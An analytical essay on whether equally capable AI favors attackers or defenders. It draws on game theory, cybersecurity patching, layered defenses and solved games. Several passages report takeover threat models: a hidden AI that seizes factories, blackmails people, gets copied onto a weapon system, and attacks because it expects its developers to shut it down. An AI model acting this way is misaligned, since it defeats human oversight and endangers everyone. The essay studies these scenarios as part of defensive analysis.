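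Suppose there are ten targets, the prize is worth the same to both sides, and force costs them the same. In equilibrium, the attacker picks one target at random and hits it with a random amount of force. The defender protects nothing 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it puts a random amount of force at every target and stops the attack in half of those cases. It therefore keeps all ten targets only 5% of the time. With n targets, the figure is 1/(2n), which is 50% for a single target and 0.5% for a hundred.

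The defender is at a disadvantage in this equilibrium even though the two sides spend the same amount on average. The attacker puts everything into one target, while the defender has to cover all ten whenever it fights. After subtracting what it spends, the defender can expect to gain no more from fighting than from giving up. When luck plays a part at each target, as in Clark and Konrad's version, the attacker spreads its force over all ten, but the result is similar, with the defender keeping them all about 4% of the time.

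If AI made force ten times cheaper for both sides, these percentages would not change, because they depend only on the number of targets and the ratio between what each side stands to gain. Equal AI cancels out perfectly in this model, and the attacker still wins 95% of the time. A superintelligent defender can't improve its odds by playing better, since the calculation already assumes that both sides play as well as possible. To have an even chance with ten targets, the defender has to value the prize ten times as much as the attacker does, or pay a tenth as much for force.

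People who play this game for money behave much as the theory predicts. Kovenock and colleagues had 96 students attack and defend four targets. In one set of auction rounds, the attackers won 68% of the time, almost exactly the 69% predicted in equilibrium, even though success was worth only 80 tokens to them and 200 to the defenders. The attackers went after at most one target 81% of the time, and the defenders protected none 30% of the time. Under lottery rules, attackers should in theory go after every target, but the students still attacked one or none more than half the time, perhaps because they noticed that one success was enough.

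### Backups and layers

The result reverses if the defender needs only one of its targets to survive. Suppose a hospital has ten generators and any one of them can keep it running. The attacker has to destroy all ten, while the hospital can protect one, chosen at random. With equal stakes and costs, the formulas of Kovenock and Roberson imply that the attacker attacks only 10% of the time and the hospital keeps its power 95% of the time.

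Most real systems combine parts that have backups with parts that don't. If the hospital has ten essential systems, having ten interchangeable copies of each instead of one raises its chance of keeping all ten systems running from 5% to 50%. That takes a hundred pieces of equipment instead of ten, and the model doesn't include the cost of buying them.

A defender can also layer protections so that an attacker has to get through all of them. If each layer independently stops 90% of attackers, three layers let through about one attacker in a thousand, and six let through about one in a million. Doubling its layers from three to six therefore lets the defender offset a thousandfold increase in attackers. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) similarly concludes that if AI multiplies the number of independent attackers, relatively small increases in the number or quality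 of defenses may be enough to compensate.

The layers must be independent. Six layers are no better than one if a stolen administrator's password opens them all, and a clever attacker will look for a way around all of them at once. The layers also have to fail for different reasons, which may be difficult to ensure if the same AI designed every one.

### Whether a point can be closed

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, a defender who can keep investing eventually does well, but in the weakest-link contests a defender with many targets does badly. The main difference is whether an attacker can always get through a single point by spending more. In the auction model, he can overcome any protection by outspending the defender. But once a software maker repairs a flaw, an attacker can't use that flaw again, however much he spends.

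A repaired flaw is a point that has been closed permanently. A guarded gate is closer to a point that stays open, as is an employee who may believe a sufficiently persuasive message. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not analyze attacks that deceive people, and suggested that others do so. If superintelligent AI can close points permanently, scale should eventually favor defense. If it only makes each side push harder at points that stay open, the number of points will matter more.

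### Repair, growth and deterrence

In the software-flaw model, a flaw is gone once the defender finds it, but patching takes time. Suppose both sides use the same AI, it finds the same 99 of 100 flaws for each, and the defender has yet to repair a tenth of those. The attacker then has about 10 usable flaws, whereas instant repair would have left none. That number rises as the shared AI improves, because the attacker also learns about every flaw the defender has found but not yet repaired. Sharing an AI with the attacker helps the defender only if the defender repairs flaws about as fast as the AI finds them.

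Fixing bugs may well take longer than finding them. Paina and colleagues estimated that, at maintainers' present pace, more than two thirds of the genuine bugs that AI reports will remain unfixed for at least a decade. Many of those bugs may not matter much, and AI can help write the fixes. But *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that known flaws and slow patching remain central to break-ins at companies, and that AI may help defenders most by shortening the time to repair.

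New flaws also keep appearing. Garfinkel and Dafoe see a decisive advantage for defense only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. Their models have a single round, and they suspect that more rounds would not change the pattern but had not checked. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws as a queue. Defenders discover and patch flaws with limited resources, and the number of attackers targeting each flaw can grow while it stays open. Discovery and patching are separate bottlenecks in this model, so a defender who uses AI to find flaws ten times faster but patches them at the old speed may still fall behind.

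All of these corrections make the defender's position look worse, but deterrence could improve it. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate how well an attack would go, not whether anyone would launch it. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and peace requires few weapons. As offense gains, they become worse off at first and then better off again, though not as well off as when defense was strong. If two rival states had equal AI that favored offense, they would therefore not always be worse off. Deterrence would help the software maker less, because the burglar has no territory or army for it to threaten.

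## The view that defenders gain more because they can prepare

Defenders may have had years to build the defenses an attacker faces. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, both sides search for flaws at the same time, but a real software maker can start searching before attackers have a copy. People who expect equally capable AI to favor defenders think this head start will matter more as AI improves, because defenders will be able to finish more of their work in advance.

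### Searching before release

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, predicts in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that once anyone can use highly intelligent flaw-finding AI, developers will run it on every change to their code and find the flaws before release. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expect the same in the long run in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They cite as a precedent the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. When developers first used fuzzers on a large scale, some people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzing is now a routine way to protect important software. The think tank CNAS (2025) finds that AI has helped defenders so far, but warns that more autonomous models could shift the advantage to attackers.

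Searching a program for flaws protects it only from attackers who search no better than its maker did. For example, the AI model Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, after years of fuzzing (automated testing with unusual inputs) had missed it. A program may stay in use for decades, so its maker has to search again whenever a better AI appears, and then get the repairs to users before attackers find the same flaws.

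The maker also has the source code and design documents, while an attacker who buys a commercial program usually gets only the compiled version. This advantage is shrinking. Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in programs whose source code was secret, and much important software is open source anyway. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, which endangers anyone who doesn't install it. Given a flaw's public identifier and the code change that fixed it, the model could write a working attack on its own, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

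Defenders keep more of their advantage inside their own networks. Lohn points out that a company can have a powerful AI read a gigabyte of its software, but an intruder can neither run such an AI on the company's machines nor send the gigabyte out without risking detection. The intruder may therefore have to use a much smaller model, even if both sides own the same one. The company's knowledge of its own network is a less reliable advantage. Rob Joyce, when he ran the US National Security Agency's hacking team, said his people took the time to know a network better than its designers did.

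### Proofs and what they cover

A search for flaws can miss some, so formal verification aims to provide a machine-checked proof that a program meets a stated specification for every possible input. If a hospital has proved that no input can make its program show one patient's records to another, no attacker can find such an input, however intelligent. Lohn thinks even superhuman attackers might be left "empty handed" if AI found and fixed most flaws, and would have fewer ways in if AI also made more systems provably secure. But today only a few small pieces of software and hardware have such proofs.

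A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. A bank can prove that its program pays out only to someone who enters the right password, but a thief who has learned the password still gets the money. The specification can also rest on an assumption that turns out to be false. Cryptographers, for example, have mostly believed without proof that their algorithms are hard to break. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. A proof that a program follows an encryption standard would still be valid after someone broke the standard.

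Programs also depend on the machines that run them. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' data apart, even though its developers wrote it in a language designed to prevent such flaws. Such languages let programmers switch off the protection in places, and they have to do so somewhere in any program that controls hardware directly. Buterin therefore wants hardware to be "correct-by-construction", meaning that manufacturers would design the production of critical components around verifying them.

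The encryption case is also good evidence that preparation helps defenders. NIST began work in 2016 on encryption that could withstand quantum computers, although it expected such computers to be more than a decade away. The new standards use different mathematics from the encryption they replace, so the weaknesses that AI found in 2026 do not affect them, and a replacement was already ready. People still had to install it, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved their deadline for doing so on their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

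### Delay and friction

Defenders can also slow attackers down. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) recommends measures such as locking an account after too many wrong passwords, limiting the speed of suspicious connections, and requiring a person's approval before anyone can delete or encrypt important files. Suppose a random four-digit code protects a door and the lock accepts five guesses an hour. Trying all 10,000 codes would take 83 days, even for a superintelligent burglar. The delay is less useful if the code is predictable, since a burglar might guess the owner's birthday on the first try.

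Delays that defenders set up in advance become more valuable when AI speeds up both sides. Suppose an intruder needs 10 hours to reach a hospital's records, and the hospital needs 20 hours to detect him and throw him out. A rule that makes him wait three hours for approval doesn't help, because he still finishes in 13. If AI makes both sides ten times faster but doesn't shorten the wait, the intruder needs four hours and the hospital needs only two, so the hospital stops him in time.

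This works only if the hospital's own response has no delays. If its managers need three hours to agree to shut down a system, the response takes five hours and the intruder wins again. They may have good reason to hesitate, since a mistaken shutdown could harm patients. Even without an attacker, a faulty software update in July 2024 disrupted banks and airlines around the world. Lohn therefore thinks that defenders need AI to be reliable more than they need it to be original, whereas attackers can tolerate more errors. Delays that slow intruders also annoy honest users, so companies may not want many.

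Lohn has also become more worried about layered defenses. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) reports his warning that they may break down when many attackers can adapt to them.

### When both sides have "AI superpowers"

Buterin applied several of these ideas to one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In that ending, a superintelligent AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread quietly until a chemical spray triggers them, and drones then hunt down the survivors.

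Buterin objects that the scenario gives enormous powers to the leading AI while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are, even though AI has cured cancer by 2029 in the same scenario. He asks what would happen if both sides got "AI superpowers", and argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings. The defending AI in this argument is slightly weaker than the attacker's, so Buterin is claiming that preparation can make up for a small gap in intelligence.

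Many of Buterin's biological defenses work against new diseases. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps, for example, reduce the spread of an airborne virus whether or not anyone has identified it. PCR tests find only genetic sequences that the tester already knows, so Buterin also wants continuous sequencing to detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment, so that attackers could not count on a weapon spreading unnoticed.

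Buterin estimates that better air could cut transmission by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and stronger immune defenses by 1.5. These multiply to 18, and he puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20, which he considers enough to stop even measles. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, and an outbreak shrinks only if that number falls below one. A factor of 10 would therefore be too small, and a factor of 18 would be barely enough. An engineered disease might also spread more easily than measles. Buterin calls such a war extremely dangerous even with these defenses.

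He thinks the risk of partial failure may be enough to deter an attacker. Suppose an AI already controls 90% of the world's resources. An attack would give it everything if it succeeded completely, but leave it with nothing if enough people survived to fight back. If the AI cared only about its expected share, it should attack only if its chance of complete success were above 90%. If it controlled only 10% of resources, it should attack at any chance above 10%. Imperfect defenses therefore deter an attacker who is already powerful and secure more than one who has little to lose or expects to lose everything anyway.

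Buterin claims that the "endgame" of computer security strongly favors defense. He extrapolates from a fall in bugs per thousand lines of code in top-quality software and from the growing use of sandboxes, which limit the damage a flaw can do. The bug trend is weak evidence because it comes from an AI-generated survey of the literature and shows the rate of bugs rather than the total.

Buterin has a better argument for readers who think secure software is impossible. *AI 2027* describes 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If together they can't write a program without serious flaws, he says, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes. It would be odd if such an AI could design a weapon to kill everyone but couldn't secure a water plant. But his argument is about what the AI could build with enough time, and an attack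 may come while the plant still runs its old software.

Buterin expects bugs to persist in two cases. The first is when human intentions are complicated, so the hard part is working out what the program should do. The second is in components that don't matter for security, where developers will use better tools to write more code instead of safer code. He thinks neither exception applies to whether an attacker can take full control of "the thing keeping us alive".

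The first exception may apply even there. A hospital needs its doctors to be able to override a drug pump in an emergency, and an attacker who can pass for a doctor may be able to use the same override. The second exception matters if unimportant programs share a network with important ones. A flaw in the hospital's parking system is harmless only as long as attackers can't get from there to the pumps. Good isolation would stop them, but the hospital has to treat the barrier between the two systems as critical.

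Buterin's case requires that physical security is run by local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control, that the AI can't hack all their defenses at once, and that people still want to defend themselves. To help with the last condition, he wants everyone to run a loyal AI on their own devices to warn them of manipulation. Kokotajlo has questioned who would really control the defending AI.

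Buterin's argument, like LeCun's, depends on nobody getting far ahead. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that if every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same. If progress is faster than exponential, a small lead can grow until nobody else can compete. He therefore favors spreading AI widely enough to prevent that.

### What a head start is worth

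Two AI companies made a similar forecast in 2026 but put more emphasis on the near-term danger. Carlini and colleagues expect defense to dominate in the long run, after a "fraught" transition in which attackers might have the advantage. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) warns that defenders have limited time to prepare before attackers use AI on a large scale. Both companies sell AI to defenders, so they have a commercial reason to emphasize its value for defense.

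Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview, hoping to give defenders a "durable advantage". OpenAI similarly asks in a policy plan whether democracies can turn a temporary lead in capability into a lasting one in defense. A lead can still matter after attackers catch up if defenders have used it to close routes of attack that attackers can't reopen.

Suppose 1,000 systems share a serious flaw, and every 30 days defenders repair half of those still exposed. If attackers get the same AI 90 days after defenders do, the number of exposed systems has halved three times, to 125, or 12.5%. The fraction exposed after a lead of L days is (1/2)^(L/30). The last column of the table assumes that nobody can repair 200 of the systems.

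| Defenders' lead | Exposed, if every system can be repaired | Exposed, if a fifth can't be |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 30 days | 50% | 60% |
| 90 days | 12.5% | 30% |
| 180 days | 1.6% | 21% |

After a 90-day lead, an attacker who wants to break into one particular hospital has a one-in-eight chance of finding it exposed, but an attacker who will accept any of the 1,000 systems still has 125 to choose from. The speed of repair matters as much as the length of the lead. If defenders took 60 days instead of 30 to repair half of the remaining systems, 35% would still be exposed after 90 days. Actual repair has been far slower. At the example's rate, defenders would fix 97% of flaws in five months, but five months into Anthropic's project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes for 26,153 findings, largely because most findings had not yet reached the people who maintain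 the code.

### Old systems and early bills

The table's last column is realistic for many organizations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes "trailing-edge" organizations, which rely on old software, have too few security staff and install repairs slowly. Proofs and pre-release searches mainly help new programs. A hospital may run a machine whose maker has closed, or one that it can't switch off long enough to repair. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* recommends protecting such systems with compensating controls, which are other protections placed around the weak system. For example, the hospital could disconnect the machine from the internet. AI can also help move old systems to safer software, and Lohn wants governments to fund ways of repairing programs while they run.

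Somebody has to pay for these preparations before any attack, often without knowing whether one will come. Suppose safer equipment costs a hospital $1 million a year and would prevent an attack that has a 1% chance of happening each year. If the attack would cost the hospital $50 million, its expected loss is only $500,000 a year, so on average the hospital saves money by not buying the equipment. If the attack would also cost patients and others $150 million, the total expected loss is $2 million a year and the equipment is worth buying, but the hospital still has no financial reason to buy it.

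Subsidies can close part of this gap. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidized AI access, training and support for organizations such as water utilities, community banks and local governments. That will help them find and repair flaws, but many will still need money for new equipment. Air filters may be easier to fund because they also protect people from ordinary colds and flu, so a building's owner benefits even if nobody ever releases an engineered disease.

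## The view that initiative and new methods favor the attacker

People who expect equal AI to favor attackers often argue that defenders can't prepare for an attack they haven't imagined in the same way they prepare for known threats. A hospital, for example, can buy air filters and repair its software because somebody has already thought of airborne diseases and software flaws. But people who make this argument tend to treat three different advantages as one. An attacker may be free to choose when and where to strike, may be able to look at the defense before choosing, and may have a method that the defender has never considered.

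### One guard and two targets

A small game shows what each advantage is worth. A guard can stand at only one of two targets, worth 10 and 6. The attacker strikes one target and gains its full value if it is unguarded, or nothing if it is guarded. Both sides play perfectly.

Suppose the guard always stands at the first target, where the attacker can see her. He strikes the second, and she loses 6. If she stood at the second instead, she would lose 10.

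She does better by choosing her post at random each night and guarding the first target 62.5% of the time. An attack on the first target then succeeds 37.5% of the time, for an average loss of 10 × 0.375 = 3.75. An attack on the second succeeds 62.5% of the time, for an average loss of 6 × 0.625 = 3.75. The attacker gains the same amount on average either way, so no amount of intelligence helps him choose. If the guard could see where he was going before she chose her post, she would lose nothing.

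Freedom to choose the target is therefore worth 3.75 to the attacker, and seeing the guard first is worth another 2.25. The same calculation applies to timing if the attacker chooses between two nights instead of two targets and the guard can work only one of them.

The guard can take away the extra 2.25 without hiring anyone or keeping her plan secret. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains that this follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. When one player's gain is the other's loss, committing openly to the best randomized plan neither hurts nor helps. If you announce that you will play rock in rock-paper-scissors, your opponent can beat you with paper, but you lose nothing by announcing that you will play each option at random a third of the time. Likewise, the guard can publish the 62.5% figure as long as nobody knows where she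 is on a given night.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used this kind of randomization to place checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs, and the US Federal Air Marshals have used it to assign marshals to flights. In such cases, one side's gain does not exactly equal the other's loss. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) proved that the best plan against an attacker who watches is usually still a good one against an attacker who doesn't. Their main condition is that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them.

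A software maker can't easily make its defense unpredictable, as the guard can. Its program either has a flaw or doesn't, and an attacker with a copy can study it for as long as he likes. A hospital can vary which machines it inspects each night, but it loses this advantage if the attacker's AI breaks into the computer that holds the inspection schedule.

### A target that only the attacker knows about

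If there is also a third target that the guard has never thought of, the attacker can take its full value whenever he wants. But he already gets 3.75 on average from the other two, so he gains by striking the third only if it is worth more than that. The table shows the guard's average loss when she doesn't know about the third target and when she does and adjusts her plan.

| Value of third target | Average loss if the guard knows about it | Average loss if she doesn't |
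|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 5 |
| 10 | 5.45 | 10 |

A third target worth 10 would hurt the guard even if she knew about it, because she would have more to cover, but not knowing about it nearly doubles her loss.

The threshold of 3.75 depends on how well the guard defends the targets she knows about. If she stood in plain view at the first target, the attacker could already take 6, so he would ignore a hidden target worth 5. If she hired a second guard and covered both known targets completely, any hidden target would be worth striking. Good defense against familiar attacks therefore pushes attackers toward new ones. She is still better off hiring the second guard, because she then loses only what the hidden target is worth.

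The attacker also has to spend resources to find a new method, which reduces his net gain. Superintelligent AI might make the search much easier, but the guard can use hers to search too. If both sides run the same model, they may find the same hidden target, just as people using the same model often find the same software flaws. This overlap helps the guard only if she searches before he attacks and there are few enough hidden targets for her to find the ones that matter.

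### Why good AI might not stop bad AI

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful good AIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Attack may be easier than defense. People may not trust a good AI enough to let it act, it may lack resources, and the safest course may be to prevent anyone from building the bad one. Byrnes doubts that better computer security, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He thinks people are unlikely to adopt the remaining, extreme options, such as forcibly preventing all AGI or relying on friendly AIs that don't accept human correction.

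Only Byrnes's first reason applies when the two AIs are equally matched. His others, distrust and a shortage of resources, leave the good AI less able to act than the bad one, however intelligent it is. In his later reply to LeCun, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes questions whether the two sides would be equal. He warns that researchers may discover how to build AIs with no regard for people before they discover how to build friendly ones that would fight on our side. This is a serious objection to LeCun's optimism, but it leaves open who would win if both kinds existed.

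In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd (2024) imagines many people controlling AGIs that can improve themselves. He thinks the first AGI to attack would probably win, by hiding and then improving its intelligence and weapons exponentially. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, so nobody can punish a betrayal in the next round.

Herd's argument combines initiative with novelty, but it also depends on the hidden AI catching up with everyone else. An AI with 1% of the world's resources, like the unaligned AI in Christiano's example, stays at 1% if it grows no faster than the rest. Hiding probably slows its growth, since it can't openly buy chips or build power stations. It would have to find a weapon that requires no more than 1% of the world's resources.

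### A surprise strike

In *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025), the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory describes two ways an AI might attempt such a strike. In the slower one, the AI first makes itself useful throughout the economy, and perhaps the armed forces, while hiding its aims. It takes control of factories and robots, then attacks everywhere at once, for example with engineered diseases and robot armies, while disabling military command.

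The faster version, which the analysis calls a "blitz", begins during or shortly after the AI's development. The AI may be superhuman at hacking but only about as good as people at long-term planning. It attacks power, finance and communications, tries to get someone to make a known pathogen, and blackmails people for resources. It relies on speed and on the number of systems it can hit before anyone responds, rather than on new methods.

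If the attacker can hit both targets on the same night, choosing at random no longer helps the guard, so she should stand at the first and lose 6. Korzhyk and colleagues' result also fails when an attacker can strike several targets. In many such games they simulated, the best plan against an attacker who watches was not a good one against an attacker who doesn't, so the defender has to know which kind she faces.

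The slower strike requires success in many areas, but the analysis also covers an attacker who needs to succeed in only one. Its "single domain theorem" holds that the whole defense fails if offense can win in any one domain that is sufficient for takeover. In its example, an AI escapes, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do so again.

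This is true by definition, but it matters only if such a domain exists. The analysis suggests that the ability to make an extremely deadly biological weapon might be enough. If so, defenders can't make up for a weak domain by strengthening the others. Suppose there are five such domains. Four have three independent layers of defense that each stop 90% of attacks, but the fifth has only one. An attacker who knows this will choose the fifth and succeed 10% of the time, a hundred times as often as in any of the others. The analysis recommends many overlapping layers and concludes that the overall balance remains uncertain.

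### The attacker's dilemma

In security, the defender's dilemma is the idea that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. Several specialists think it misleading. Guido (2014), in *Re: C2*, a message to a security mailing list, pointed out that attackers have limited resources too and can't invest equally in every way of breaking in. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, argued the reverse, that a defender needs to notice only one sign of an intruder to start responding. The more machines the intruder reaches, the more likely someone is to notice him. Bejtlich added that this depends on how much of the network the security team can see, which is often not up to them.

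Bianco (2022), in *Five Lies & a Truth*, calls the reverse of the defender's dilemma the attacker's dilemma. He argues that the defender's dilemma applies only to the moment of entry, whereas a real attack has many stages and the attacker has to avoid detection at all of them. Suppose an attacker needs ten steps to steal a hospital's records and has a 90% chance of getting through each one unnoticed. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

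The need to go unnoticed at every step also limits how much a new method helps. If an attacker has a zero-day that makes the first of ten steps certain to go unnoticed, his chance of success rises only from 35% to 39%, because he still has nine ordinary steps ahead, each with a 90% chance of going unnoticed. Bianco makes the same point when he calls an exploit "only a foothold" and tells defenders to concentrate on what intruders do afterward. A new method helps much more if it removes steps. With the same odds per step, a two-step attack succeeds 81% of the time.

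Better AI on both sides could shift the outcome heavily toward either the attacker or the defender. If the burglar's chance at each of the ten steps rises to 99%, he succeeds 90% of the time, but if it falls to 80%, he succeeds only 11% of the time. Small differences in skill therefore matter more when an attack has many steps, which gives a superintelligent attacker a strong reason to look for one with fewer.

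Detecting intruders by their behavior is also difficult. In an account by the Santa Fe Institute, the game theorist Justin Grana notes that normal behavior on a network is hard to define, since a new employee finding his way around can look like an intruder. If a hospital's monitoring wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 daily log-ins, its staff have 100 false alarms to investigate every day. An AI could investigate them all, but the intruder's AI can learn to behave like a new employee.

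Traps produce fewer false alarms because honest users have little reason to touch them. Suppose one in ten of the hospital's files is a decoy that raises an alarm when anyone opens it. An intruder who opens 20 files at random has only a 12% chance of missing all the decoys. If his AI can recognize and avoid half of them, his chance rises to about a third. The defender knows which files are fake, while the attacker has to work it out, so giving both sides equally capable AI doesn't remove this advantage.

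### Clausewitz on surprise

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz argued in *On War* (1832) that defense is the stronger form of war, even though attackers often have surprise on their side. An attacker gets one complete surprise, when his whole force attacks the defender's, but the defender can surprise him repeatedly during the battle because the attacker has to approach by road in plain view while the defender stays hidden. The defender also knows the ground and gains from every delay. Clausewitz still saw a reason to attack, because defense aims only to preserve what one has, while attack can conquer something new.

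Clausewitz thought that surprise looks very useful in theory but seldom achieves much in practice. Preparing for a war took months, and an enemy could guess the purpose of the depots and long marches. An army could more easily surprise an enemy with something that took only a day or two, but such actions rarely decided a war. He thought that the greater the effect of a surprise, the harder it is to carry out. He allowed exceptions, such as Napoleon's defeat of Blücher's scattered army in 1814, though he thought Napoleon had been lucky.

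His rule may not hold for superintelligent attackers. It held for armies partly because a large effect needed a large force, which was hard to hide. An engineered disease could have an enormous effect without an army, and a computer attack may need no preparation that the victim can see. The rule fits the slower AI takeover much better, because building factories and robot armies would leave plenty of evidence, though a defender would still have to recognize what they were for.

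Clausewitz also described how attackers had repeatedly overcome the defenses of their day. When troops learned to maneuver faster, defenders moved behind rivers and onto high ground. When attackers learned to go around those positions, defenders stretched their lines, and attackers then broke through where the lines were thin. Defenders responded by keeping their troops together and out of sight. He thought another powerful new method of attack was unlikely, but expected defense to adapt if one appeared. His history supports the claim that defense recovers from new methods of attack, provided the defender survives long enough to change.

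### When there is no second attack

An irreversible attack, such as one that kills nearly everyone, removes that condition. Some of Bianco's replies also depend on further attacks. He points out that an intruder who is caught has to replace his tools, and that defenders can improve their defenses between attacks. Neither helps if the first attack succeeds and cannot be reversed.

Another reply fails because an irreversible attack may be quick. *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), also by Bejtlich, concedes that an intruder who stays only briefly and takes little is harder to detect, but considers this good for the defender. That is reasonable when the intruder is stealing files, since a short visit limits how much he can steal, but it doesn't limit the damage if he needs only a minute to open a dam.

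In the guard's game, the average loss also stops being a useful measure if losing either target would be fatal. The values of 10 and 6 no longer matter, so the guard should divide her time equally between the two targets, and the attacker succeeds half the time. If he knows of a third fatal target that she doesn't, he succeeds every time. A hidden target no longer has to be worth more than some threshold, because any fatal one is better for him than a known target she might be guarding.

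The attacker still has to complete many steps, which helps the defender because she can stop the attack before the last one. Traps also help if they work before the damage is done. Watching for an attack's effects helps only if they appear early enough. Doctors watching for sick patients would notice the delayed-action diseases in *AI 2027* too late, though the continuous sequencing that Buterin recommends might catch them in time.

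The attacker still faces some uncertainty. Neither side can rehearse the complete attack in the real world, and a new method may fail the first time anyone uses it. A cautious attacker with a lot to lose might therefore never try. But according to the Existential Risk Observatory's analysis, an AI might accept poor odds because it expects its developers to shut it down or replace it anyway, or because it overestimates its chances. If 14 attackers each make one independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, there is about a 51% chance that at least one succeeds. Defenders can reduce that figure by learning from failed attempts, but only if they notice them and change their defenses before the next one.

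## What happens in games when both players are nearly perfect

People who think preparation wins and people who think initiative wins disagree about which role is better when neither side makes mistakes. We can't rerun wars with perfect players to find out, but computers now play some board and card games perfectly, and others far better than any human. Depending on the game, equal and extreme skill either leads to a draw, which fits the idea that equal AI cancels out, or exposes an advantage built into the rules, which fits the view that structure decides the outcome.

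### Working backward from the end

Zermelo's theorem (1913) guarantees that a game like chess has a definite result under perfect play. If the game is small enough, you can find that result by working backward from the end.

Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With one to three stones left, the player to move takes them all. With four left she loses, because whatever she takes leaves her opponent one to three. With five, six or seven she wins by leaving four, and with eight she loses again. So the player to move loses whenever the number of stones is a multiple of four. The first player wins from 21 stones by taking one, and loses from 20.

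If both players choose at random, each wins almost exactly half the games, whether they start with 20 stones or 21. If both play perfectly, one player always wins from 20 stones and the other always wins from 21. Improving both players equally therefore made the starting position more important.

### When players hide information

Working backward doesn't settle games such as poker, where a player who always plays the same cards the same way reveals their hand. The minimax theorem covers these games. Under the theorem, a game has a value if its two players have a limited number of options and one's gain is the other's loss. One player can guarantee winning at least that value on average, and the other can guarantee losing no more. They may have to choose at random to do so, as the guard with two targets did.

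The value doesn't have to be zero. Suppose Ann and Bob each put $1 in a pot, and Ann draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low. Only she sees it. She can give up the pot or bet another $1, and Bob can then fold or pay $1 to see the card. If he pays, Ann wins with a high card and loses with a low one.

Ann's best plan is to bet every high card and to bluff with a third of her low ones. Bob's best plan is to pay to see two thirds of her bets. On average, a high card then earns Ann $1.67 and a low card costs her $1, so she gains 33 cents a hand. Bob can't reduce that by being cleverer, because he doesn't know which card she has, so Ann would still gain 33 cents a hand if both of them became superintelligent.

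### What solved games show

*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes three levels of solving a game. A game is ultra-weakly solved when we know its value, weakly solved when we also know a strategy that achieves that value from the starting position, and strongly solved when we know the best play from every legal position.

Hex shows how little a player may learn from the lowest level. Two players place stones on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. The board's geometry makes a draw impossible, and the strategy-stealing proof rules out a guaranteed win for the second player, so the first player must have a winning strategy. But the proof doesn't show her which moves to make on a large board.

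Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta ran dozens of computers for 18 years before he could announce in 2007 that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, as Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reports. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports the same result for Othello, which has about 10²⁸ possible positions. Takizawa's software can still guarantee at least a draw if an opponent departs from the best line of play at any point.

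Computers have since solved smaller games more completely. Böck produced a table of results for every Connect Four position, which people had thought infeasible, in 47 hours on a single processor core. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) covers all 15,765,750 possible deals of a small game, and the computation took 92 minutes on 20 cores. Chess and full-size Go are still unsolved.

Poker needs a different kind of solution because the players have to randomize. Bowling and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, computed a nearly perfect strategy for a two-player version with fixed bet sizes. They found that under perfect play the dealer wins an average of between 0.088 and 0.090 big blinds a hand, or about 90 cents if the big blind (the larger of two forced bets) is $10.

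| Game | Result of perfect play |
|---|---|
| Checkers | Draw |
| Othello | Draw |
| Connect Four | First player wins |
| Gomoku (five in a row) | First player wins |
| Hex | First player wins |
| Nim, with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 | Second player wins |
| Go on a 5 × 5 board | First player wins by 25 points |
| Two-player limit hold'em | Dealer wins about 0.09 big blinds a hand |

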